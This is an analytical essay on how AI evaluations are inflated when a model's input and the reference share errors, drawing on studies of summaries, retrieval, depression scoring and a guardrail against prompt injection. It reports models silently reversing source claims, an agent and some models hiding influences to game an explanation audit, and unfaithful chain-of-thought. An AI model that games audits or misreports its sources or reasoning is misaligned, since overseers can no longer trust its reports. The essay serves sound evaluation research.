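Errors in the AI's output and the reference become linked when the reference influences the AI, the AI influences the reference, or something else influences both. Epidemiologists draw similar distinctions between kinds of measurement error. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, illustrates them with historical research on whether belief in powerful gods made societies more complex. If believers keep flattering records of their own society, belief distorts the measurement of complexity. If rulers of complex societies rewrite religious history to suit themselves, complexity distorts the measurement of belief. And if some societies kept better records of everything, belief and complexity will appear to go together even if neither affected the other.

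On the ward, the shared signal passes from the reference to the AI, because the assistant receives the wristband score as input. The AI need not copy the score or even receive it in its original form. Any input computed from the reference is enough to raise the measured score, as long as it retains some of the reference's error. The averaging assistant passes on only half of the wristband's error and still gains 0.29.

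The AI can influence the reference when the people who produce the reference see the AI's output first, like the supervisor who has seen the test scores. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccine decisions in New York City and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and were free to reject them.

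Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the reference with the share of the reference's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 went from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its own suggestions. For one theme, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

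GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its accuracy didn't change and the whole rise of 0.32 comes from the change of reference. The figure of 0.47 may still be wrong, because the themes are a matter of interpretation, unaided crowdworkers disagree a lot, and some of the suggestions may have helped workers notice things they would otherwise have missed. The people who saw suggestions failed the test questions about as often as the others and felt more confident in their work, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from either check. Experts may be affected too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the average agreement between expert annotators and a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once the experts saw the model's suggestions.

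In the model of the ward, a more accurate reference can make the audit worse. Suppose an annotator's unaided judgement is T + E, the AI's output is T + U, and the annotator records the average of the two as the label. The label correlates 0.82 with the target, up from 0.71 for the unaided judgement. The AI's true validity is still 0.71, but its measured validity is 0.87 against these labels, compared with 0.50 against the unaided judgement.

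The AI and the reference can also share errors because they draw on a common source, even if neither has access to the other. In the "Mirror" evaluations of depression that Li and colleagues criticise, for example, the model's input and the recorded score both come from the same interview. On the ward, suppose the nurse had based her ratings on a transcript of the patient's conversation with the assistant, and had made exactly the errors in U. The assistant that uses only its own evidence would then score 1.00, the averaging one 0.87 and the copier 0.50. This reverses the earlier ranking of the own-evidence assistant and the copier, although the assistants are unchanged.

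Typhoid testing provides an example from medicine. Doctors often check new typhoid tests against blood culture, which almost never gives a false alarm but finds only about half of the people who are ill. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) considers a hypothetical new test that detects 80% of cases. If the two tests miss patients for unrelated reasons, the new test also detects 80% of patients with a positive culture, so the study measures its detection rate correctly. If their results correlate at 0.4 among the ill, the new test detects 96% of patients with a positive culture, because many of the patients it misses are ones the culture also missed and the study counted as healthy. The same study would report that the new test correctly clears 84% of healthy people instead of the true 90%, because it counts ill patients whom only the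 new test identifies as false alarms. Storey and colleagues consider it unlikely that a new test would be unrelated to the reference tests, since they tend to detect related things in related ways.

Language models learn from similar text and are trained with similar methods, which matters when an auditor uses one model's verdicts as the reference for another. In the experiment on vaccine conversations, Llama's labels scored 0.44 against the unaided crowd's labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's, although neither model had seen the other's work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found their errors so alike that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. An auditor who used the panel's majority vote as the reference would give full marks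 on those items to any model that made the same mistake.

Some of those 51 items may have had the wrong answer on record, in which case the judges agreed because they were right. It is also unclear why AI judges make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists four possible causes, which its data cannot separate: shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions among the human raters, and disagreement between those raters. The inflation is the same whichever explanation is correct, but the explanation matters for choosing a better reference.

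### A reference without errors

A shared signal inflates the measured score only through E. If the wristband were perfect, E would be zero for every patient. R would then equal T, the term Cov(A, E) would vanish, and measured validity would equal true validity for every assistant. The copier would score 1.00, and that score would be accurate because the copier would be right about every patient in the audit. An auditor who is sure that the reference contains no errors, and who only wants to know whether these particular reports are accurate, doesn't need to worry that the AI has read it.

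An audit with a perfect wristband still can't show how an assistant would perform without one. In that audit, the assistant that copies the wristband scored 1.00 and the one that listens to patients scored 0.71. On a ward without wristbands, the copier would have nothing to report, while the listener's validity would still be 0.71.

Whether sharing the signal inflates the score can depend on which score the auditor uses. If the wristband reads ten points too high for every patient, that constant error doesn't affect a correlation. But an auditor who measures the average difference between report and reference would find no difference for an assistant that copies the wristband, and would penalise one that reports the correct level.

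### Xiao's definition and the limits of a perfect AUC

The derivation so far concerns correlations. With separate errors, the AUC, the chance that a positive case outscores a negative one, behaves in much the same way. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) splits an AUC computed on faulty labels into four kinds of pair, according to whether each case is really positive or negative. Let p be the share of labelled positives that are truly positive, and n the share of labelled negatives that are truly positive. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the AI's score, adding up the four kinds gives

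measured AUC − 0.5 = (p − n) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With p = 0.8 and n = 0.2, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.74. Faulty labels move every detector's measured AUC towards 0.5, the value for guessing, but don't change the detectors' ranking as long as p is larger than n. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches a matching result for training. If labels flip at a fixed rate within each class, a system that learns to maximise the AUC on the faulty labels also maximises it on the correct ones.

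*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption. It studies a detector that guards AI email assistants against malicious instructions hidden in the messages they read. The detector raises an alarm if the wording of an assistant's reply is too similar to that of the stored messages. Operators of such a detector want to know whether a reply will make other assistants carry out the hidden instruction. But the original developers labelled replies by whether they contained a fixed phrase, so the labels, like the detector, depended on wording.

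Xiao writes B for the target label, C for the label the evaluation actually uses, and φ for a surface feature such as textual similarity. The detector's score must depend on φ alone and never fall as φ rises. The evaluation is then *criterion-contaminated* if it meets three conditions:

- it scores the detector against C;
- φ and C are positively correlated;
- C and B disagree in some share of cases.

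This definition is broad. It does not require the detector and the labels to make the same errors, and Xiao says explicitly that it does not assert any increase in the AUC. Suppose the auditor on the ward sorts patients into "distressed" and "calm" by their wristband scores. The assistant that uses only its own evidence meets all the conditions, with its evidence as φ, because that evidence correlates with a wristband that is sometimes wrong. Yet its errors are separate from the wristband's, and its measured score is too low. An evaluation that meets Xiao's definition can have an inflated score, but whether it does depends on the separate-errors condition.

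Xiao's main result is that a perfect AUC against C is compatible with any AUC from 0 to 1 against B. The proof uses an artificial population in which each case has a score and a lottery number, drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The detector reports the score, and C is positive if the score is above 0.5. Every case that C labels positive therefore outscores every case it labels negative, so the AUC against C is 1.

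Now choose any number a from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Let B be the same as C when the lottery number is at most a, and the opposite of C otherwise. A true positive then has a score in the upper half with probability a, and a true negative has a score in the lower half with probability a. Pick one of each at random:

- With probability a², the positive is in the upper half and the negative in the lower half, so the positive has the higher score.
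- With probability 2a(1 − a), both are in the same half, and the positive has the higher score half the time.
- Otherwise the positive is in the lower half and the negative in the upper half, and the positive has the lower score.

The AUC against B is therefore a² + a(1 − a) = a. With a = 0.75, a detector that looks perfect has a true AUC of 0.75. With a = 0, it ranks every true negative above every true positive. Xiao gets an AUC of exactly 1 with another target, which is positive only when the score is above 0.75. That target disagrees with C in a quarter of all cases, so disagreement between the labels need not lower the AUC.

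So an AUC against C, however high, does not by itself guarantee a minimum above zero for the AUC against B. The population in the proof is artificial, and the proof gives no reason to think that real detectors with near-perfect scores are usually bad. The construction breaks the separate-errors condition as thoroughly as possible, since anyone who knows the true label can tell from the detector's score whether C is wrong. Under separate errors the result would be impossible, because by the formula above the measured AUC could reach 1 only if the labels and the detector were both free of errors.

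Extra knowledge about how the detector's scores are distributed can restore a guarantee on the measured AUC. Xiao's sufficient condition compares the score distributions under the two sets of labels using the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of scores. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε₊ between the score distributions of the true positives and the labelled positives, and at most ε₋ between those of the true negatives and the labelled negatives, then the AUC against B and the AUC against C differ by at most ε₊ + ε₋.

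For example, if both distances are at most 0.05, a measured AUC of 0.98 means a true AUC of at least 0.88. The bound can be larger than the actual gap. In the artificial population with a = 0.95, both distances are 0.05, so the bound is 0.10, but the actual gap is 0.05. To use the bound, an auditor needs some evidence about how the detector scores true positives and true negatives, and the labels in C cannot provide it.

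## When is it valid to judge an AI against its own input?

A reference can only be wrong about something in particular. Carla's wristband score of 33 is badly wrong as a measure of her distress, but it cannot be wrong about what the wristband displayed. Whether an audit is contaminated therefore depends on what the auditor claims to have found out. The argument has five steps:

1. An audit supports a claim, and the claim determines the target.
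2. The reference's error is the difference between the reference and that target, so the same reference has different errors under different claims.
3. A shared signal inflates the measured score only if the AI's output follows the reference's error.
4. If the claim is about the input itself, the input contains no error as a reference, and there is nothing to inflate.
5. If the claim is about something that the input merely describes, the input usually contains errors, and an AI that reads it can repeat them.

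The same comparison can therefore be valid for one claim and contaminated for another. The correlation of 0.997 on the ward accurately measures how closely the reports follow the wristband, but it is far too high as a measure of how closely they follow the patients' distress.

Using the reference signal as an input undermines an audit only for some claims, even though the data flow is the same for all of them. This answers a possible objection to the second step, that contamination depends only on where data flowed. An auditor who banned every such flow could not check summaries against their source documents.

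Xiao describes a real case from computer security. AVClass is a program that infers a malicious file's malware family from the labels antivirus products give the file. Its evaluation used reference labels drawn from related antivirus evidence. Agreement with such labels is good evidence that AVClass summarises antivirus labels, but weaker evidence that it names the right family. AVClass was substantially less accurate on MOTIF, a dataset whose family names come from experts' threat reports. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

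The table applies the argument to five kinds of audit.

| The auditor compares the AI's output with | Claim the score can support | Claim the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The document that the AI summarised | The summary matches the document | The summary is true |
| Passages that a search supplied | The passages support the answer | The answer is correct |
| The effect of a cue that the auditor planted | The AI's explanation mentions what changed its answer | The answer is correct |
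| Written rules that the AI knows | The AI obeys the rules | The AI serves people's interests |
| A user's stated preferences | The agent applies the profile | The agent serves the user |

### Summaries

If a discharge letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, a faithful summary repeats the wrong dose. The auditor should give the summary full marks for faithfulness to the source, but should not use that score to judge whether the dose is correct.

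Some evaluations leave out cases where a faithful summary and a true one differ. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, sets out a scheme for labelling summaries that assumes the document does not contradict knowledge of the world. This assumption makes labelling easier.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark, has one test that checks long answers against a supplied document and another that has models answer factual questions from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the document test and 63.2% on the memory test, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0% and 76.4%. GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% and 16.0%. Because the tests use different questions, they don't identify answers that were faithful to the document but false. But the scores suggest that an auditor can't infer one ability from the other.

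Even a claim that a model is faithful to its source can be hard to test when the source is accurate. If a text places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the model answers "Paris", the model may have used the text, its memory or both. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) distinguishes use of the text from memory by supplying false texts. If the text implies that the tower is in Rome, the answer "Rome" shows that the model used the text.

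### Models that override their sources

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, applied this idea to summaries. They built 940 pairs of documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two in a pair differ only in that claim, such as whether infants should sleep on their backs or on their stomachs. Models summarised each document in one sentence. A separate language model then judged whether the summary matched the document, without being told which version it was reading. On a sample of 100 summaries, the judge's verdict on faithfulness always matched the majority verdict of five human raters.

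A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if it separately noted that the claim might be wrong. All 22 model versions were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Larger models tended to do worse. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

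Some of these overrides were silent. On safety-related topics, including health misinformation and stereotypes, one version of Tulu 3 reversed 46.9% of the claims it disagreed with, without comment. Before preference training, the figure was 6.2%. Claude Sonnet silently reversed only 1.3% and refused to summarise 46.6%. The study counts refusals as unfaithful although they mislead nobody, so the gaps overstate how much the models covertly rewrote.

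Safety training explains part of the effect. When Zahraei and colleagues removed safety examples from a small model's training data, its faithfulness on the safety-related documents rose by 7.5 points, but its overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. They attribute much of the rest to the model relying on what it already knows, for instance when a document contains an incorrect sum.

A benchmark of accurate, harmless documents can't detect any of this, because a model that reports the document and a model that reports its own beliefs will write the same summary, and both will score well. None of the eight earlier datasets that Zahraei and colleagues reviewed contains safety-related claims, though they say two of the eight partly cover factual conflicts between a text and a model's knowledge.

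If a model reverses the document's claim about infants, its output is medically true but misreports the document, and an auditor who scored it against medical knowledge would mark it correct. Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where the model is asked to report what a source says. They accept that a model should step in when someone wants to know whether to drink bleach. Their documents are more emphatic than most real ones. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claim and almost never by reversing it.

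### Answers from retrieved text

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which is supposed to answer from them. Evaluators often score whether the passages support the answer. This is a fair test of whether the model followed that instruction, but it can reward the model for repeating false claims in the passages.

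Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, inserted false statements into retrieved passages, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. As the tampering increased, the system's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 43.5%. An earlier version of the work had reported that the share of unsupported answers also fell, from 28.9% to 12.2%, which made the system look more reliable. Fasolino has since withdrawn this support measure. It compared answers with the corrupted passages, so an answer that copied a falsehood counted as well supported. It also counted every refusal to answer as supported, and refusals became more common. With refusals excluded, the unsupported share fell only from 33.1% to 25.4%.

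Support scores can also be high when the model receives no passages to support its answer. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) scored a model's answers to 250 questions. The average faithfulness score was about 0.90 when the model received passages and 0.978 when it received none, because the answers had no passages to contradict.

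The best system under one claim may be among the worst under another. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, tested several systems on 47 scientific questions, each with ten documents. GPT-5.5's answers were the closest in wording to reference answers that the organisers had kept hidden, yet an AI judge found support in the documents for only 56% of its statements. A stricter system, which filtered out weak passages and unsupported citations, reached 78% but was further from the reference answers. Michaels and Johnson conclude that evaluations should reward grounding in the documents. That suits readers who need to check the answer, but those who only need a correct one may be better off with GPT-5.5. Similar wording is a poor measure of correctness, though, and the support scores come from a single uncalibrated judge.

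Even when a cited document supports a model's statement, the model may not have used the document to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes citations that support a statement from citations the model relied on. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations failed the test of reliance. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree.

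### Cues that the auditor plants

An auditor can find out whether a model used an input by changing that input and checking whether the output changes. On the ward, the auditor can do this without knowing how distressed Anna is. She could copy Anna's data, change the wristband score from 82 to 22 and leave the conversation unchanged. If the assistant's report drops from 8 to 2, the score influenced it, and an explanation that mentions only Anna's voice is unfaithful.

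The same design works with a hint. The auditor adds a suggested answer to a question, checks whether the model switches to it, and looks for the hint in the model's explanation. Her reference is the record of what she changed and what effect it had. The model has to receive the hint because she is measuring its effect, but she must not let the model see the record. If it knew what she had changed, it could name the change without any insight into its own reasoning.

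Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested explanations in this way across whole inputs. They divided each question into parts, such as the numbers in a maths problem, and had five language models rate each part's influence on their answer from 0 to 1. They then replaced each part three times, leaving the others unchanged, and recorded how often the answer changed. In their example, a model choosing between two job applicants rates one applicant's lateness at 0.7 and the wording of the question at 0.3, but its answer flips when the wording is changed and stays the same when the lateness is.

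The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the ratings and the measured influence. Averaged over the five models, it ranged from 0.965 on maths problems to 0.458 on questions that require unstated reasoning steps. Some of that range reflects how clearly each part affects the answer in a given kind of question, so the score doesn't measure honesty alone.

The main finding is that the auditor's choice of which parts to check can penalize honest ratings. Each check costs money, so she might concentrate on the parts that the model calls important. But her measurements are noisy, so even an honest rating loses points when she checks it. Suppose a part changes the answer half the time. With three replacements, the variance of her estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083, so an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average each time she checks it. If the model rates the part 0 instead,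 she doesn't check it and the model loses no points.

In a simulation, an agent that maximised its score under this rule rated 36.9% of the parts at zero to avoid checks. Reserving a tenth of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the ratings made about 98% of ratings truthful. Real language models also hid influences when the researchers showed them the expected payoffs, but did so much less reliably when the models had to work out the incentive themselves. The study gives little reason to think these models would game such an audit unprompted. But it shows that the audit can go wrong when the AI's output influences how the auditor produces the reference, even though sharing the input is harmless.

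Replacing one part of the input at a time can miss the influence of parts that duplicate each other. If a wristband score and a nurse's note both indicate distress, replacing either one may not change the model's output, and the auditor will record that neither had any influence. The test accurately measures the effect of changing a single part, but it is a less accurate guide to how the model reasoned.

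### Written rules and user profiles

AI companies publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum standard: a model should consistently satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. The framework extracts statements from the specification, writes prompts to test them and has the judge score the responses. This audit is valid even if the specification is an input to the model, because it tests whether the model follows the specification.

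A failure is more informative than a pass, since even a judge from the same company flagged it. When the judge gives a pass, it might have misread a rule in the same way as the model, which would inflate the score even as a measure of how well the model follows the rules.

A model can follow its specification without being aligned, because a specification is only somebody's attempt to write down what the model should do. It may be deficient, omitting something users need, or contaminated, containing a rule that mainly protects the company. A model that has learned the specification will reproduce either fault, and an audit against that specification will count the fault as a success.

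A specification's rules may even conflict, in which case no model can fully obey them. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a specification contains such conflicts. The paper also notes that the version used to train a particular model is unknown, so an auditor could mistake obedience to an old rule for disobedience.

The same problem affects personal agents, which book and buy things for a user. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models on simulated bookings. Each agent received the user's preferences, a spending limit and instructions such as which personal details to ask about before sharing. The models handled between 2% and 82% of the bookings correctly, so following stated instructions was evidently hard for them and is worth measuring. Adding two unnecessary fields marked "recommended" to a booking form raised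 the share of bookings in which agents sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%.

A simple rule-based program handled every booking correctly without understanding any user. Liu states that the benchmark measures how well an AI follows instructions under pressure, and that its labels are design choices, not measured human preferences. A simulated user has no wishes beyond the script, so following the script is the same as serving the user. A real user's profile may be out of date or omit what matters today, so following it may not serve the user.

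Liu's results suggest that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on what a user's profile leaves out. In one test, agents had to cancel a subscription while the company offered discounts or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, the agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. When the user had simply asked to cancel, the agents accepted an offer or paused the subscription in 168 of 1,343 attempts, nearly all of them by three models. An audit limited to stated preferences would have missed these cases.

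Part of the benchmark tests more than recall. In some bookings, the profile says the user is undecided and wants the agent to ask, so the agent cannot find the answer in its input. The agents asked in only 46% of these bookings.

### The independence rule

In Quigley and Maynard's framework, the auditor's standard must play no part in the agent's workings or its history. The agent must have learned its mappings from words to meanings independently of that standard. If it had learned them from the auditor's own list, a perfect match would show only that it had learned the list.

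Quigley and Maynard conclude that two auditors with different standards examine the same agent and differ only in their results. This conclusion alone would not reveal the problem with the wristband audit, because the auditor could switch to the nurse's ratings without changing any of the assistant's reports, even if the assistant copies the wristband. She can find the problem by applying the requirement about how the agent works and where its mappings come from. To check this, Quigley and Maynard have her record the origin of each component. If she supplies a tool that translates the agent's internal states into meanings, the tool counts as part of her measuring instrument, and the agent gets no credit for it.

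The rule suits claims about the world better than claims about compliance. An audit of whether a model follows its developer's specification is just as valid if the model was trained on that specification. Even when the rule is met, an AI and its auditor may make the same errors because they rely on the same faulty source.

### Is agreement with the best evidence a good sign?

A developer might argue that the wristband audit is valid because the wristband is the best evidence available on the ward, and a good assistant's reports should agree with the best evidence.

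Even if all of this is true, agreement with the wristband doesn't measure quality. The assistant that copies the wristband agrees with it more than the one that averages it with the conversation, even though the second is more accurate. The wristband may be the best single piece of evidence, but it is sometimes wrong. The assistant is most useful when a patient says something that reveals such an error, and each time it corrects one, its agreement with the wristband falls.

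Requiring a model to rely on its input can also make it less accurate. In Fasolino's experiment, a small language model answered 83.7% of questions correctly from memory but 77.6% when it had to rely on untampered passages. Given true but irrelevant passages, it refused every question, including ones it could answer. The experiment tested only one model on 37 distinct questions about well-known facts, and the memory test required a different instruction, so the gap may not hold for facts that a model was not trained on.

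Inputs often help. Bal and Puhan scored how well answers addressed the question, and the average was between 0.66 and 0.70 with retrieved passages and 0.29 without. Refusals may account for part of the difference, because their standard instructions told the model to say so if the passages contained too little evidence. This result is a reason to give the model the passages, just as the wristband's accuracy is a reason to give its score to the assistant, but neither justifies using the same material as the reference when the claim is about something else.

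The developer's argument justifies treating low agreement as a warning, because an assistant whose reports barely correlate with a reasonably accurate wristband needs investigating. But the auditor shouldn't demand a correlation much above 0.71, which is what perfect judgement would achieve in the statistical model. If the ward has no other reference, the auditor can still report how consistently the assistant relays the wristband score, and state that nobody has yet tested whether it understands the patients. That consistency would be evidence of reliability, which is how Li and colleagues read scores from a shared source.

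## How large is the inflation when input and reference come from one source?

Language models predict depression scores much better from a person's answers to questions about depression than from other text. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which models read text about the person's symptoms, and the predicted scores correlated with the recorded scores at 0.70 and 0.73. When models in other studies read Facebook posts or life stories, the correlations were 0.37 for depression and 0.43 for neuroticism, a related personality trait. These studies used different people, models and scales, so the gap could have many causes. Li and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of evaluation on the same people.

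### Two interviews with the same people

The 110 participants, recruited at a university, filled in questionnaires and then had two interviews during one visit. The life-history interview came first and resembled an initial clinic appointment, with broad questions about education, relationships, sleep, exercise, health and the future. The diagnostic interview consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. The participant's diagnostic score was the number of symptoms present.

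Three language models each read one transcript at a time and decided which of the ten symptoms the person had. Li and colleagues instructed the models to answer "no" for any symptom the transcript didn't mention. They then added up the "yes" answers and compared the total with the diagnostic score. They also compared the models' predictions with the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire that the participants had completed before the interviews. For that comparison, they also gave the models the questionnaire's items.

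| Model | Diagnostic score, predicted from the diagnostic interview | Diagnostic score, predicted from the life history | Questionnaire, predicted from the diagnostic interview | Questionnaire, predicted from the life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Reading the diagnostic interview improves GPT-4 Turbo's performance by 0.33 when the reference is the score from that interview, but not when the reference is the questionnaire. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to criterion contamination, since the prediction and the diagnostic score come from the same interview.

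They conclude that the 0.90 measures reliability, not validity. *Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement, for example how closely two clinicians agree when they score the same interview. On this view, GPT-4 Turbo acted as a second scorer. The 0.57 estimates validity, because the model worked from one conversation and the clinician from another. It is also a good result by the psychology benchmarks that Li and colleagues cite, under which a correlation above 0.30 between two different methods is already strong.

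### Does 0.90 measure reliability?

The numbers fit well with the view that GPT-4 Turbo acted as a second scorer. When people scored the same diagnostic interviews, their median agreement across the ten symptoms was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.90. The task was also close to transcription, because the participants had answered "yes" or "no" to each question and the model mostly had to find the answer.

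The questionnaire results support the same conclusion. The diagnostic score correlates only 0.58 with the questionnaire. A model that merely reproduced that score, with a correlation of 0.90 and errors unrelated to the questionnaire, would correlate 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52 with the questionnaire, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.53.

But this calculation also shows that the fall from 0.90 to 0.53 is a poor measure of contamination. Even a flawless scorer of the diagnostic interview would have reached only 0.58, because the interview and the questionnaire disagree about many participants, and some of that disagreement is due to errors in the questionnaire results.

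The fall from 0.90 to 0.57 is also hard to interpret because the life-history interviewers asked about sleep and appetite but rarely about the other symptoms, which left the models with less information. One participant told the life-history interviewer about eating healthily and not being picky, then reported a recent change in appetite in the diagnostic interview. The model reasonably answered "no" based on the life history, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake. A model reading the life history would have lost points in such cases even if the diagnostic score had been free of errors.

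Some of the gap also came from how the models handled the harder transcript, the life history. They often mistook past distress for a current symptom. When Li and colleagues changed GPT-4 Turbo's low-confidence "yes" answers to "no", its correlation with the reference rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for the life history and stayed at 0.90 for the diagnostic interview. This shrank the gap by about a fifth without changing the contamination.

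The published correlations allow a rough estimate of the inflation itself. If two measurements have separate errors, the correlation between them is the product of their true validities. The diagnostic score, the questionnaire and GPT-4 Turbo's life-history predictions give three such correlations:

- 0.58 between the diagnostic score and the questionnaire
- 0.57 between the diagnostic score and the life-history predictions
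- 0.55 between the questionnaire and the life-history predictions

Only one set of validities fits all three: 0.78 for the diagnostic score, 0.75 for the questionnaire and 0.74 for the life-history predictions. Dividing 0.53 by the questionnaire's 0.75 gives a true validity of about 0.71 for the predictions from the diagnostic interview. On these assumptions, the measured 0.90 was too high by about 0.19 and the measured 0.57 was too low by about 0.17. The two transcripts would then have been about equally useful for judging depression, and the gap of 0.33 would come from inflation of the first figure and attenuation of the second.

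This estimate assumes that errors in the three measurements are unrelated, which is probably false. All three come from the same person on the same day, and someone who played down their symptoms on the questionnaire may well have done so in both interviews. Such shared errors would make all the estimated validities too high, and the true inflation would be larger than 0.19. Because of the extra questionnaire items, the predictions compared with the questionnaire were also not exactly the same as those compared with the diagnostic score. The sample of 110 people is small, and the 95% interval around the 0.57 runs from 0.46 to 0.69.

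With the questionnaire as reference, all three models still did somewhat better from the diagnostic interview than from the life history. Their rankings of the participants correlate with the questionnaire at 0.61 from the diagnostic interview and 0.55 from the life history for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.62 and 0.53 for GPT-4o, and 0.58 and 0.47 for Llama. With the diagnostic score as reference, the diagnostic interview's advantage is 0.28 to 0.35. Most of that advantage therefore disappears with the questionnaire, but some of it may reflect real information about depression.

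The participants had a median age of 20 and an average of 1.8 of the ten symptoms, so the figures may not carry over to a psychiatric clinic. Newer models have also replaced all three that were tested. A current model might perform considerably better with a life history but has little room to improve on 0.90 with the diagnostic interview, so the gap could narrow even if the contamination remains.

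### A guardrail tested against a fixed phrase

The gap is larger in Xiao's study of the guardrail against malicious instructions in emails. On the original test set of 2,995 cases, where the labels depended on a fixed phrase, the guardrail had an AUC of 0.998.

Xiao then collected new replies and recorded whether assistants that later read them acted on the unwanted instruction, which is much closer to what an operator wants to know. In the test, 32 of 144 replies led assistants to act on the instruction. The AUC for separating these 32 from the other 112 was 0.76, but for separating them from 384 legitimate replies it was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

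Xiao does not treat the difference between the AUCs of 0.998 and 0.76 as the effect of contamination, because the two figures come from different populations. The old test set has no record of what later assistants did. None of the new replies contains the fixed phrase, so the old rule would give them all the same label, and an AUC needs both positive and negative cases. Nobody can therefore calculate both scores on the same set of replies. The replies changed along with the label, and either change could have lowered the AUC.

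The AUC of 0.53 also depends on which legitimate replies Xiao included. In the main round of testing, half of them were quotations or reused templates that the user had asked for. The detector looks for copied wording, so it wrongly flagged every one that reproduced the requested text in full. An inbox with fewer such requests would probably have produced a higher AUC. The comparison was also unstable, with an AUC of 0.41 in one round and 0.64 in the other.

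The drop is consistent with Xiao's proposition that a perfect AUC against a contaminated label guarantees nothing about the target, but it doesn't measure how much the label contributed. An operator who relied on the 0.998 would have badly overestimated the guardrail's performance on these new replies.

### When detectors of unfaithful reasoning detect wrong answers

The shared signal can be simple, such as whether an answer is right. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their reference was human judgements from FaithCoT-Bench, a public collection of 1,364 explanations by four language models.

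The human annotators marked 340 explanations as unfaithful, and 233 of these (69%) accompanied a wrong answer. Of the 963 explanations marked as faithful, 29% accompanied a wrong answer. A detector that never reads the reasoning and calls an explanation unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong would have an AUC of about 0.70, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares.

Angdembay and colleagues calculated this baseline for the 633 explanations on which they could run all the specialised metrics, and got 0.696. The best of those metrics scored 0.651, and the difference could be chance. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning beat the baseline on the full set, with 0.782 against 0.703. The baseline needs the answer key, so nobody could use it to monitor a model on new problems, but it shows that a metric can get a respectable score while measuring little about the reasoning.

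Even the AUC of 0.651 depends on reading the metric in reverse. The metric deletes one reasoning step at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the model relied on its stated steps. Read that way, the metric had an AUC of 0.349, which is worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a justification built around a predetermined answer depends more on each step.

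Right and wrong answers were analysed separately to find out what the methods detect apart from correctness. Within each group, all answers are equally right or wrong, so detecting correctness can't improve a method's results.

| Method | AUC on correct answers | AUC on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised metrics | 0.63–0.67 for the three that beat chance | None detectably above chance |
| Language model as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |

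The metrics pick up something besides correctness, but only when the answer is right. There is no sign that they work on wrong answers, which account for most of the unfaithful explanations, though the samples are small enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

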